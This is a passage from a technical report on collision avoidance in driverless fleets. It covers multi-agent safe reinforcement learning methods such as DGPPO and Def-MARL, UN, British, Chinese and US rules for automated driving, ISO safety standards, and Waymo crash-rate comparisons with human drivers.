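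The idealised version of this procedure, with finitely many states and no randomness, provably converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no vehicle can improve the result by changing its own policy alone without breaking the shared constraints. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. If two robotaxis stand nose to nose in a narrow street and each has a policy of staying put, neither gains by reversing alone, because the other would not move forward. For larger problems, a neural-network approximation of the procedure reportedly achieved higher rewards and fewer violations than existing methods in simulated tests, although this does not show that it eliminates violations.

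### Barrier functions for a changing set of neighbours

Shields and barrier functions check every state instead of an average. In traffic, however, a vehicle's neighbours come and go, so a barrier function with a fixed list of inputs doesn't work. Graph-based barrier functions treat each vehicle as a point linked to the neighbours within its sensing range. A neural network combines the information from these links and should give almost no weight to distant vehicles, so that the result hardly changes when one enters or leaves the range. Every vehicle uses the same network, so the group can be any size.

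One such method, GCBF+, has worked with more than a thousand agents, but nobody has verified that its learned barriers are valid everywhere. It also needs a model of how the vehicles move and an existing policy that performs the task.

DGPPO, the method in Zhang and colleagues' paper on discrete barrier functions, needs neither. It runs the current policy in simulation and trains a network to predict the worst violation that will follow from each state. Zhang and colleagues prove that this worst future violation is a valid barrier function, so the software can learn one by observing a policy. Training improves performance on the task where an action satisfies the barrier condition, and reduces the violation where it doesn't. The method counts only violations when it takes the average and requires that average to be zero, so good behaviour in one state can't offset a violation in another.

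The researchers tested DGPPO in seven simulated tasks, such as reaching targets among obstacles or moving an object together. Most tests used three agents, and one task also used five and seven. They compared it with a multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian and with InforMARL, a learning method for groups to which they added penalties for safety violations. Nearly 100 percent of DGPPO's agents stayed safe for a whole run, and they did the task about as well as agents from methods that neglected safety. In one task, replacing the learned barrier with the raw safety constraint lowered the safety rate by about 15 percent. The car approaching a wall had the same problem when its barrier measured distance but did not account for braking.

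The guarantee holds only if the learned function satisfies the barrier condition in every state, which the paper describes as hard to achieve in practice.

### Def-MARL and the epigraph form

PPO-Lagrangian becomes unstable when no constraint violation is allowed, because its multiplier can only rise. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) introduces Def-MARL, a method that rewrites the problem to avoid the multiplier.

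Let $D(\pi)$ be the group's total delay under the joint policy $\pi$, or any other measure of poor performance. Let $H(\pi)$ be the worst violation by any vehicle at any step. It is positive if any vehicle ever breaks a constraint, and zero or negative otherwise. The state-wise problem is then

$$\min_{\pi}\ D(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(\pi)\le 0.$$

The epigraph form adds one variable, $z$, as an upper limit on the delay, and minimises that limit:

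$$\min_{\pi,\,z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad H(\pi)\le 0,\quad D(\pi)\le z.$$

The solution is the same, since the lowest limit that a safe policy can meet is the lowest delay that a safe policy can achieve. The two conditions hold together exactly when the larger of $H(\pi)$ and $D(\pi)-z$ is at most zero, so one can write

$$\min_{z}\ z\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{\pi}\ \max\{H(\pi),\,D(\pi)-z\}\le 0.$$

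During training, the software learns the policy that minimizes the maximum for each value of $z$. While driving, it searches for the smallest $z$ at which that maximum is zero or less.

Suppose there are only two policies. A cautious one has a delay of 50 seconds and always keeps 1 metre more than the required clearance, so $H=-1$. A hasty one has a delay of 30 seconds but once lets a vehicle come half a metre too close, so $H=0.5$.

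| Permitted delay $z$ (s) | Maximum for the cautious policy | Maximum for the hasty policy | Better policy | Is this $z$ acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.5 | Hasty | No, 0.5 is above zero |
| 50 | 0 | 0.5 | Cautious | Yes |
| 60 | −1 | 0.5 | Cautious | Yes |

The smallest acceptable value of $z$ is 50, which selects the cautious policy. At $z = 40$, training favours the hasty policy, and only the search over $z$ rules it out. Safety therefore depends on choosing $z$ correctly while driving.

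Training is steadier than with a Lagrange multiplier, which multiplies the violation and so causes large, erratic updates when it is large. The method instead subtracts $z$ from the delay, so a large $z$ does not have this effect. During a trip, $z$ acts as the group's remaining allowance for delay. A group that starts with 50 seconds and loses 10 has 40 left.

Each vehicle can search for its own $z$ using a network that predicts its future violations. In theory, connected vehicles should share these values and all adopt the largest. In tests with three agents, skipping this exchange made little difference. A buffer against prediction errors mattered more. In one task, the buffer raised the share of agents that stayed safe for a whole run from 93.4 to 100 percent but slightly reduced performance.

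The simulations covered eight tasks and used the same kinds of baseline as the DGPPO tests. In six tasks with three agents each, about 98 to 99 percent of Def-MARL's agents stayed safe for a whole run. The baselines could come close to its safety or its performance, but not both. A policy trained with eight agents also worked with 512 at the same density, keeping 99.5 percent of them safe. But the other 0.5 percent is two or three agents per run, so the group still fell short of the strict requirement.

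Zhang and colleagues also flew Crazyflies, which are very small drones. Three drones had to pass through a narrow corridor and cover three goals, starting from 16 different arrangements. With Def-MARL, they learned to go through one at a time and succeeded in every run. The researchers compared this with model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead. A central planner using this method never succeeded, because it left some drones behind. When each drone was assigned a goal, the central planner succeeded in 87.5 percent of runs, and separate planners for each drone succeeded in 62.5 percent. Def-MARL also succeeded in all nine runs with seven drones.

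In a second task, two drones had to keep a moving target in sight without getting too close to it. All 16 runs with Def-MARL were safe, compared with 7 of 16 for the separate planners. The central planner was also safe in every run, but it lost sight of the target for more than twice as long. A method that is safe in all 16 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 17 percent.

### Layered safety and conflicts among three or more

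Def-MARL and DGPPO rely on training to resolve conflicts between constraints. Choi and colleagues address these conflicts directly by calculating two safe sets for each pair of vehicles, one that assumes both vehicles cooperate and a smaller one that assumes the other vehicle does the worst it can. They prove that a vehicle can avoid collisions if it is in the cooperative safe set with every neighbour and outside the worst-case set with at most one. The vehicle coordinates with that neighbour, and its other neighbours can keep clear of it whatever it does.

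The method has three layers. In training, the policy receives a penalty when more than one other vehicle is within a set range and getting closer, so it learns to avoid crowded encounters. If several vehicles are close anyway, the software selects the most urgent one. A safety filter then corrects the vehicle's action to avoid a collision with that neighbour. The filter is off for the first half of training, and the required distance then grows gradually, because a strict filter from the start would make the policy too cautious.

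The method was compared with DGPPO and an exponential barrier function, a hand-designed filter, in simulated drone flights. All the policies were trained with four drones. In the test with eight, the drones started and finished in two parallel lines in random order.

| Method | Goals reached, 4 drones (%) | Time steps with a near collision, 4 drones (%) | Goals reached, 8 drones (%) | Time steps with a near collision, 8 drones (%) |
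|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGPPO | 96 | 0.04 | 100 | 9.1 |
| Exponential barrier function | 100 | 0 | 93 | 8.8 |
| Layered safety | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Each test had 25 runs. The comparison somewhat favours layered safety over DGPPO, because layered safety had an exact model of how the drones move while DGPPO had to learn from experience. Still, a method that looks almost perfectly safe with four vehicles can fail badly with eight, so a fleet operator should test with the largest groups its vehicles will encounter.

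In a hardware test, three drones using a policy trained with the filter passed through two shared waypoints and landed after 12.95 seconds. With a policy trained without the filter, the flight took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from its first waypoint and that drone had to go round again. A filter may therefore work better with a policy that was trained with it.

Another simulation modelled air taxis around San Francisco, which have wings and can't stop in the air, so they can't use braking as a fallback. When eight aircraft merged into one route, near collisions took up 0.021 percent of the recorded time with layered safety, compared with 0.055 percent under a policy trained without any safety measure. Where two routes with 16 aircraft crossed, layered safety only reduced the figure from 0.058 to 0.056 percent. The proof covers conflicts from one vehicle's point of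 view, but its neighbours' evasive manoeuvres can still interfere with each other.

### Keeping a safe action available at the next step

The paper with the shared budget avoids all conflicts between constraints by relying on cars' ability to stop. From any state that its braking barrier allows, the vehicles can satisfy every constraint at once if they all brake fully, so none has to choose between avoiding the car ahead and avoiding the car behind. Engineers call this recursive feasibility, because each safe step guarantees that another one exists.

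In the three-car example, full braking would stop B after 18.75 metres. C would then have 23.75 metres to stop but would need 28.1 metres. The filter would therefore have excluded this state and held C further back earlier.

Computation can stay manageable despite the large number of pairs, because each vehicle's filter checks only the neighbours the vehicle could reach before both have stopped. With 30 to 50 vehicles on the simulated Aachen roundabout, even the most constrained vehicle had only 9 to 12 such neighbours. Each filter took 8 milliseconds per step on average with 50 vehicles. With 20 or more vehicles, a central filter for the whole group took longer than the 100 milliseconds available, and it was no safer.

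When the filtered policies replaced recorded human drivers on the roundabout, every vehicle reached its destination, so there was no lasting deadlock. Only 2 percent of the vehicles stopped before entering, compared with 13.8 percent of the human drivers. But the ride was much rougher: typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) was about four times the human value.

The proof requires all the vehicles to cooperate and every message to arrive without delay. If a broadcast is lost, two cars may calculate different budgets, and their shares may no longer add up to a safe total.

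### Why some recent methods still limit expected cost

In *CARGO*, also from November, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) train automated vehicles to merge onto a motorway among human drivers. They limit each automated vehicle's expected discounted cost. They don't argue for this limit, but two features of the task make it a natural choice.

Without firm limits on what the human drivers may do, no policy can guarantee zero collisions, but an expected cost is still well defined. The cost is positive even without a collision, whenever a vehicle is closing in on the one ahead or the one behind is closing in on it, and it grows as the time to collision falls. A cost limit of zero would forbid a car from ever approaching the car in front, and a human driver coming up from behind could break it.

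These are good reasons to limit that particular cost on average, but a separate limit on contact could still apply in every state, under stated assumptions about the human drivers.

CARGO also divides the duty to give way during training. It uses the worst predicted outcomes to estimate how much more risk a vehicle's action caused than a safer alternative would have, then assigns larger corrections to the vehicles that caused more. Lower risk to one road user can't cancel higher risk to another in this calculation. In dense simulated traffic, CARGO had a crash rate 56 percent lower than the best competing method and a success rate 66 percent higher. A cut of that size would reduce ten crashes per hundred merges to about four, which is a large improvement but far from a strict guarantee.

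Computing time is another reason to avoid a filter. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, argue that filtering is hard to scale when many constraints depend on each other, as at a busy intersection. They use the barrier condition as a training reward instead. In a simulated four-way junction, this reward gave better overall results than rewards based on distance or time to collision, but a reward can't guarantee safety. The November paper on recursive feasibility, which both co-authored, weakens the objection for vehicles that can all communicate, since its filter remained fast with 50 of them.

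### How much small robots and simulated junctions can show

Small robots avoid collisions more easily than cars because they need less space to stop relative to their size. The model vehicles in the simulations by Xu and Alrifaee have a wheelbase of 16 centimetres and a top speed of 1 metre per second. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, they stop within 10 centimetres, less than two thirds of their wheelbase. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 16 metres, about six times its wheelbase. Relative to its size, the car has to look almost ten times further ahead, and it is far more likely to enter an inevitable collision state.

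The drones also had unusually good information. In the flights by Choi and colleagues, a motion-capture system measured their positions 100 times a second, and a single laptop ran all the policies. These flights show that real machines can carry out the planned movements, but they provide little evidence about vehicles that have to detect each other with their own sensors and communicate over an unreliable network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Def-MARL's framework leaves out noise, disturbances and communication delays.

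The simulated roundabout is closer to real driving, since it used full-size vehicles, a real map and recorded traffic. But the selected periods had only cars and vans, with no pedestrians or cyclists, and every vehicle cooperated. The comparison with human drivers also covered only 4.4 vehicle-hours, which 4,000 robotaxis on the road at the same time would drive in about four seconds.

Cooperation is probably the biggest difference. With only a few robotaxis per square kilometre, most of the vehicles near any one of them have human drivers, who don't broadcast their routes or accept a share of a safety budget. The filter by Choi and colleagues has a version that assumes these drivers do the worst they can, but it needs more room. An operator could use the cooperative method between its own cars and a worst-case method with all other vehicles, but the separate proofs don't automatically cover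 the combination.

The experiments apply most directly to places where one operator controls nearly all the moving vehicles at low speed, such as a charging depot or an automated car park. Even there, the software needs a separate way to protect people who walk between the cars.

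## What must makers show under current regulations and standards?

A public authority has to decide whether a driverless vehicle may use the road, even when proofs and simulations persuade engineers that its controller is safe. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first global rules on what makers of an automated driving system (ADS) must show. It adopted the same technical requirements as both UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because the two regulations come under separate treaties with different members.

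### Legal force

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, including Japan and South Korea. According to AFP, makers will be able to sell a vehicle produced in one of these countries in the others without further checks. The regulation is not yet in force. In a notice issued on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them, meaning at least 13, do so, the regulation will be adopted and take effect when the six months end. That many objections are unlikely, since the parties that voted in June were unanimous. François Guichard, secretary of the working party behind the rules, told AFP that he expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

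The United States, Canada and China have not joined the 1958 agreement. They voted for No. 26 under a separate 1998 agreement, which does not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals. No. 26 does not bind makers in a country until that country writes it into national law. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each party should start a process to adopt all or part of the text, and must explain in writing if it finds that it can't.

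### What a maker must submit

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, quotes the driving requirement in the January 2026 draft that the behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the ADS must aim to make it less severe. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, adds that the ADS must comply with traffic laws and have a safe fallback.

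The word "cause" fits reading (b), in which the requirement covers the vehicle's own conduct and not every contact. The European cut-in rule specifies braking, reaction time and visibility, but the draft sets no numerical performance limits. The maker therefore has to argue that its vehicle handles cut-ins well enough, and the authority has to decide whether it agrees.

The maker sets this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Under the UN rules, the safety case must conclude that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk in its operational design domain (ODD). The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA, lists four kinds of evidence: a description of the vehicles and their operation, a safety analysis, test results and proof of good safety management. The maker must then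 explain why these are enough together. For example, ten million simulated kilometres support a claim about night driving only if the simulator reproduces glare and people in dark clothing.

The maker must also run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and handling hazards from development to road use. According to Sidley, internal and external auditors check it periodically. If the maker relies on simulation, it must show that the simulator is credible, and the authority may ask for demonstrations or further tests. Once the vehicles are in service, the maker must monitor them, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authority. Each vehicle carries a data storage system that records what the ADS did.

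The drafters knew that this departed from ordinary vehicle rules. In March 2026, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the texts rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

A fixed test treats all makers alike, but a maker can tune its software to pass, and the test covers only situations its designers thought of. A safety case can cover any design and any hazard, but the company seeking approval writes it, so much depends on how rigorously the assessor examines it. Mutual recognition makes this more serious because a lenient authority's approval would also open the other countries' markets. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists a review of the mutual recognition provisions among the drafting group's future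 topics.

### The competent and careful driver

Regulation No. 185 requires a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. This driver is hypothetical, so the maker has to define it. A guidance document will explain how to do this, without adding obligations. The latest version, GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026), dates from 13 November. The forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

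One drafting proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes two approaches without presuming that either is better. A maker can compare the automated driving system (ADS) with a reference driver, check whether it behaves like a good driver, or do both. The maker must explain its choice and account for national differences. If it uses data on real drivers, it must select and interpret them properly.

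A reference driver can be modelled with a simple calculation. Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat crosses an unlit street and becomes visible 33 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A model driver who reacts in 1 second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops within 30 metres. One who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs 37 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. An ADS that hit the pedestrian would therefore be judged at fault under the first model but excused under the second. Both reaction times are plausible for a careful person at night, so the maker's choice between them can decide the result.

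Software can also pass the comparison while being worse than a person at part of the task. An ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs only about 20 metres to stop, so it could recognise the pedestrian 10 metres later than the faster model driver and still do equally well. That seems acceptable when the pedestrian walks straight across, but less so when a child hesitates at the kerb and a person would have slowed down on seeing her.

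An assessor who looks at behaviour would notice that the vehicle failed to slow down, even if the child stayed on the pavement. In this respect, the behaviour-based approach resembles a constraint on the states a vehicle passes through. But the assessor can examine only the situations that come up during the assessment, and these don't show how often the ADS would fail in others.

### When a collision counts as a failure

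Makers will have to report occasions when the automated driving system (ADS) failed to meet its driving requirements, and a draft of the annex gave "collision" as an example of such a failure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* records a proposal to delete the example, on the grounds that other road users cause some collisions and that some are unavoidable, such as when somebody suddenly appears in the vehicle's path.

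This reasoning is sound, since a car that another driver hits from behind at a red light has breached no requirement. But a maker shouldn't be the only judge of who caused a crash, so an authority would do better to receive reports of all collisions and determine the cause afterwards.

The deletion is not among the late amendments to the global technical regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*) or Regulation No. 185 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026), so the example probably remained in the texts that countries approved. The question may come up again, because the European Commission has since proposed further changes to the rules on monitoring and reporting.

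Sentient Futures, an organisation that took part in the talks, proposed including animals among the "other road users" whom the duties protect. Some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, and the drafters also postponed a decision on this proposal until after the June vote.

### Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses the same benchmark, worded as "careful and competent". A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A Statement of Safety Principles will guide the minister who applies the test, and the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft with ten principles. Most describe behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, responding early to hazards and adapting to the weather. Under the sixth, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of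 road users, which should rule out a fleet that makes car occupants safer at the expense of cyclists.

The Act would allow a standard higher than that of careful and competent drivers. The department proposes requiring driverless vehicles only to match those drivers, partly because nobody has defined a higher standard and partly because stricter British rules would delay deployment. It still expects this to improve road safety, since the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk or distracted.

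The department rejected a numerical target and said expecting zero collisions was unrealistic. Early British fleets will be too small to prove a collision rate statistically, and some police forces have kept unreliable records. The minister also has to decide before the vehicles have a collision record.

These are good reasons not to use a rate as the entry test. The department's reasoning is weaker where it infers that vehicles which behave well will collectively be as safe as careful drivers. A person who drives well for an hour can usually drive well for the next, but software can drive for a week with an examiner aboard, make no mistakes, and still contain a fault that appears once in 10,000 hours. The Act requires annual monitoring, which may reveal such a fault, but only after it has occurred on the road.

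The consultation ran until September 2026. The department then had to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* by techUK, a technology trade association. A summary of the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses, Department for Transport* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework.

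### China and the United States

China has gone further than the 1998 agreement requires by issuing a binding national standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no person within their operational design domain (ODD). Each must be at least as safe as a "qualified and attentive" human driver and pose no unreasonable risk, according to The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles*.

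China's safety standard for autonomous driving systems requires makers to carry out simulation, field and road tests during development, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). The standard also covers remote assistance and replaces a voluntary one from 2024, TechNode reports. The industry ministry had said the standard would build on the global regulation and add more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

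The United States helped write the global regulation and voted for it, but Sidley thinks the country almost certainly won't adopt it as US law. A safety case is hard to fit into the US system because American makers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for approval, and federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective.

No federal safety standard currently requires the operator of a US fleet to submit a safety case, although individual states set their own conditions and NHTSA can order a recall if a defect appears. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long comment period in July 2026, and the possible chapters include safety cases, management systems and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

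### One missed pedestrian in six standards

The UN rules let makers choose their engineering methods, and most makers draw on technical standards. These are generally voluntary, and each deals with different causes of harm. Suppose a robotaxi travelling at 50 km/h on an unlit street does not brake for a pedestrian in a dark coat.

ISO 26262, whose second edition appeared in 2018, covers faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken camera chip or a software bug. Engineers rate the severity of the possible injury from 1 to 3, the exposure (how common the situation is) from 1 to 4, and the controllability from 1 to 3, where 3 means the people involved could rarely prevent the harm. A table in the standard converts these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. The result is the same as adding the three ratings. A total of 10 means level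 D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

| Fault | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian detection fails in city traffic, with no driver | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| The same, with a driver who would prevent the harm at least 90 percent of the time | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Detection fails only in a situation most drivers meet less than once a year, with no driver | 3 | 1 | 3 | A |

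A higher level requires more rigorous development and testing. For hardware at level D, the usual target is fewer than $10^{-8}$ dangerous random failures per hour. At that rate, the earlier fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drives 21.9 million hours a year, would have about one such failure every four or five years.

The last row shows a weakness of the method for fleets. The exposure ratings describe how often an individual driver meets a situation, so one that a large fleet meets every day can still get the lowest rating. An operator should therefore rate exposure for the whole fleet, which would often lead to a stricter level.

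A driverless vehicle may fail to detect a pedestrian even when nothing is broken, for example because a dark coat against wet asphalt gives the camera too little contrast. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such insufficient performance, along with foreseeable misuse. Under the standard, the maker must look for "triggering conditions", the circumstances that expose these weaknesses. It must then change the design or the operational design domain (ODD) and test whether the remaining risk meets a criterion it set in advance. It must also search for unknown hazardous situations, for example by driving many kilometres in varied conditions.

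If the car can recognise the dark coat only from 15 metres, the maker could add a thermal camera or reduce the car's speed. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second squared, the car can stop within 15 metres from about 42 km/h. From 50 km/h, it would hit the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. A lower speed limit on unlit streets would keep the car from reaching speeds at which it can't stop in time, and under ISO 21448 the maker would record the limit as a design measure against a known weakness.

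The weakness may come from the way the software learned. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with machine learning in vehicles, including the choice and checking of data. Suppose a network detects 99.99 percent of pedestrians by day and 95 percent in the dark, and 2 percent of the test images show darkness. Its overall score is

$$0.98\times 0.9999+0.02\times 0.95\approx 0.9989,$$

or 99.9 percent. The average hides the fact that the network misses one pedestrian in twenty at night, much as an average-cost constraint can hide a dangerous junction. To find this, the maker has to define darkness as a separate test condition and collect enough images of it.

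This analysis is harder for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model performs the whole task from perception to decision, because there may be no separate pedestrian detector to test. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN drafting group examine such systems because their decisions are hard to reproduce and the causes of a crash are hard to trace. The group has yet to decide whether these systems need their own requirements.

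ISO 34502, published in 2022, sets out how to test an automated driving system with scenarios. The scenarios cover disturbances to perception, to the surrounding traffic and to the vehicle's own motion. In a scenario with a pedestrian, a tester could vary the lighting, the wetness of the road, and the pedestrian's coat, walking speed and starting distance. Ten values for each make 100,000 combinations, so most of the testing has to be done in simulation. But the standard applies only to limited-access highways, where pedestrians are rare. A robotaxi maker can use the same method for city streets but has to choose the scenarios itself.

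Two further documents cover the whole safety argument. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on design, testing and activities after deployment for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* exempts systems already in use or under development when it was published, which leaves out the robotaxis then on the road. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition dates from 2023, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It lists many hazards and mistakes that a maker might overlook, but does not prescribe a technology or a maximum collision rate. For example, an assessor could use it to ask why a maker's evidence on pedestrians includes so few people in dark clothing.

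### Where a proof about a controller fits

None of these regulations and standards demands a state-wise guarantee against collisions. The UN requirement not to cause a collision is worded almost as strictly, but a maker only has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. ISO 26262 recommends formal verification, among other methods, for software at levels C and D. Formal verification shows whether the software matches its specification, but the specification could still be wrong about how far the car's sensors can detect objects at night. A maker could in principle get approval for a policy trained with an average-cost constraint if its other evidence were good enough.

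A proof can still do useful work inside a safety case. Suppose a maker has proved that its safety filter prevents all contact as long as the brakes perform as specified, the sensors detect everyone in time and other road users stay within stated limits, such as those that IEEE 2846 tells makers to consider. If the software implements the filter correctly, a fatal collision can happen only when at least one assumption fails. The rate of fatal collisions $\lambda$ then satisfies

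$$\lambda\ \le\ \sum_i \lambda_i\,q_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the number of times per hour that assumption $i$ fails, and $q_i$ is the chance that such a failure leads to a fatal collision. The proof reduces a question about all possible traffic to a list of narrower questions that the maker can investigate separately.

Those questions can still be hard to answer. Suppose each car meets two crossing pedestrians per hour at night, and one missed detection in ten leads to a death. To stay within the European indicative figure of $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, the car may miss at most one pedestrian in two million, even if no other hazard causes any deaths. Showing this with 95 percent confidence takes about six million encounters without a miss. A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive five hours a night would have that many encounters in 150 days, while a test fleet of 50 cars driving the same hours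 would need about 33 years.

The maker also has to find out what its cars fail to detect. A pedestrian the car misses doesn't appear in its log, so someone has to compare the log with data from a second sensor or review the recordings. This work is still necessary with a proof, but the maker then knows which failures to count. Without a proof, a maker that trains perception and planning together may not find out that something is wrong until there is a collision or near miss.

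Regulators are also interested in such early signs. In October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of possible safety indicators on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 0.883 means the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 percent of the time. Because normal driving is far more common than crashes, most of the indicator's alarms would still be false. A maker with a proof could add more specific indicators, such as how often the car first recognises a pedestrian at less than the detection distance assumed in the proof.

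## How close do driverless fleets come to avoiding all collisions?

Driverless fleets still have collisions. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) counts 2,450 separate crashes on US public roads between 2021 and August 2026 that involved an automated driving system (ADS), though some of the cars had a safety driver. Many of the crashes did almost no damage. According to Waymo, 41 percent of its collisions with vehicles and fixed objects changed no vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mile per hour.

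A crash count means little without the distance driven and a comparable figure for human drivers. US operators must report crashes to the federal safety regulator, NHTSA, but not how many miles they drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so most of the evidence is about Waymo.

### Waymo compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares their crashes with a human benchmark and includes crashes that were somebody else's fault.

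| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The intervals are calculated from the Waymo crash counts implied by the published figures (about 183, 80 and 3). The reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Errors in the benchmark, which the intervals don't account for, are a more serious concern.

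Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury figure, because about 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. It does not adjust the figures for airbag or serious-injury crashes in this way, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

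The comparison also has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars contribute miles to the total, so both must count. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the first number would nearly double its apparent crash rate relative to human drivers.

Empty cars could distort the injury figures, because a robotaxi on its way to a pick-up has nobody inside to hurt. Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved an empty vehicle. Somebody was injured in 28 percent of the driverless crashes he compared, 44 percent of those with a passenger aboard, and 66 percent of the human-driven crashes. Empty cars therefore explain about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven crashes. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is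 in the car, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how large the reduction in injuries would be if every car were full.

A larger problem in judging legal compliance from these figures is that the benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, while the standard in the UN and British rules is a competent and careful driver. Waymo says it can't calculate that driver's crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Even if careful drivers had only a third of the average injury-crash rate, though, Waymo's rate would still be about half of theirs.

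### Who else has checked, and what about other fleets?

One of Waymo's own peer-reviewed papers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction relative to human drivers in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate comparison of liability claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that comparison, in which Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Against people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so better vehicles explain little of the difference.

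The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only the crashes in federal reports from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate is 68 percent lower, with an interval of about 60 to 76 percent that accounts only for the uncertainty from the small number of crashes.

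For injury crashes, the insurers' institute found a reduction of 81 percent, close to Waymo's own figure. Its overall reduction is smaller, mainly because it includes milder crashes, which robotaxis avoid less well. Results also varied by city, with a reduction of 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than the human drivers' rate.

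The institute counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, 10 for Zoox and 10 for other companies, but had no mileage data to calculate their crash rates. For Tesla, Kothari's article reports a total of 10 million autonomous miles. That distance would be too short for a firm conclusion about severe harm even with a complete crash record, because average human drivers would have only about two serious-injury crashes over it. The federal data don't cover Baidu's and Pony AI's fleets in China.

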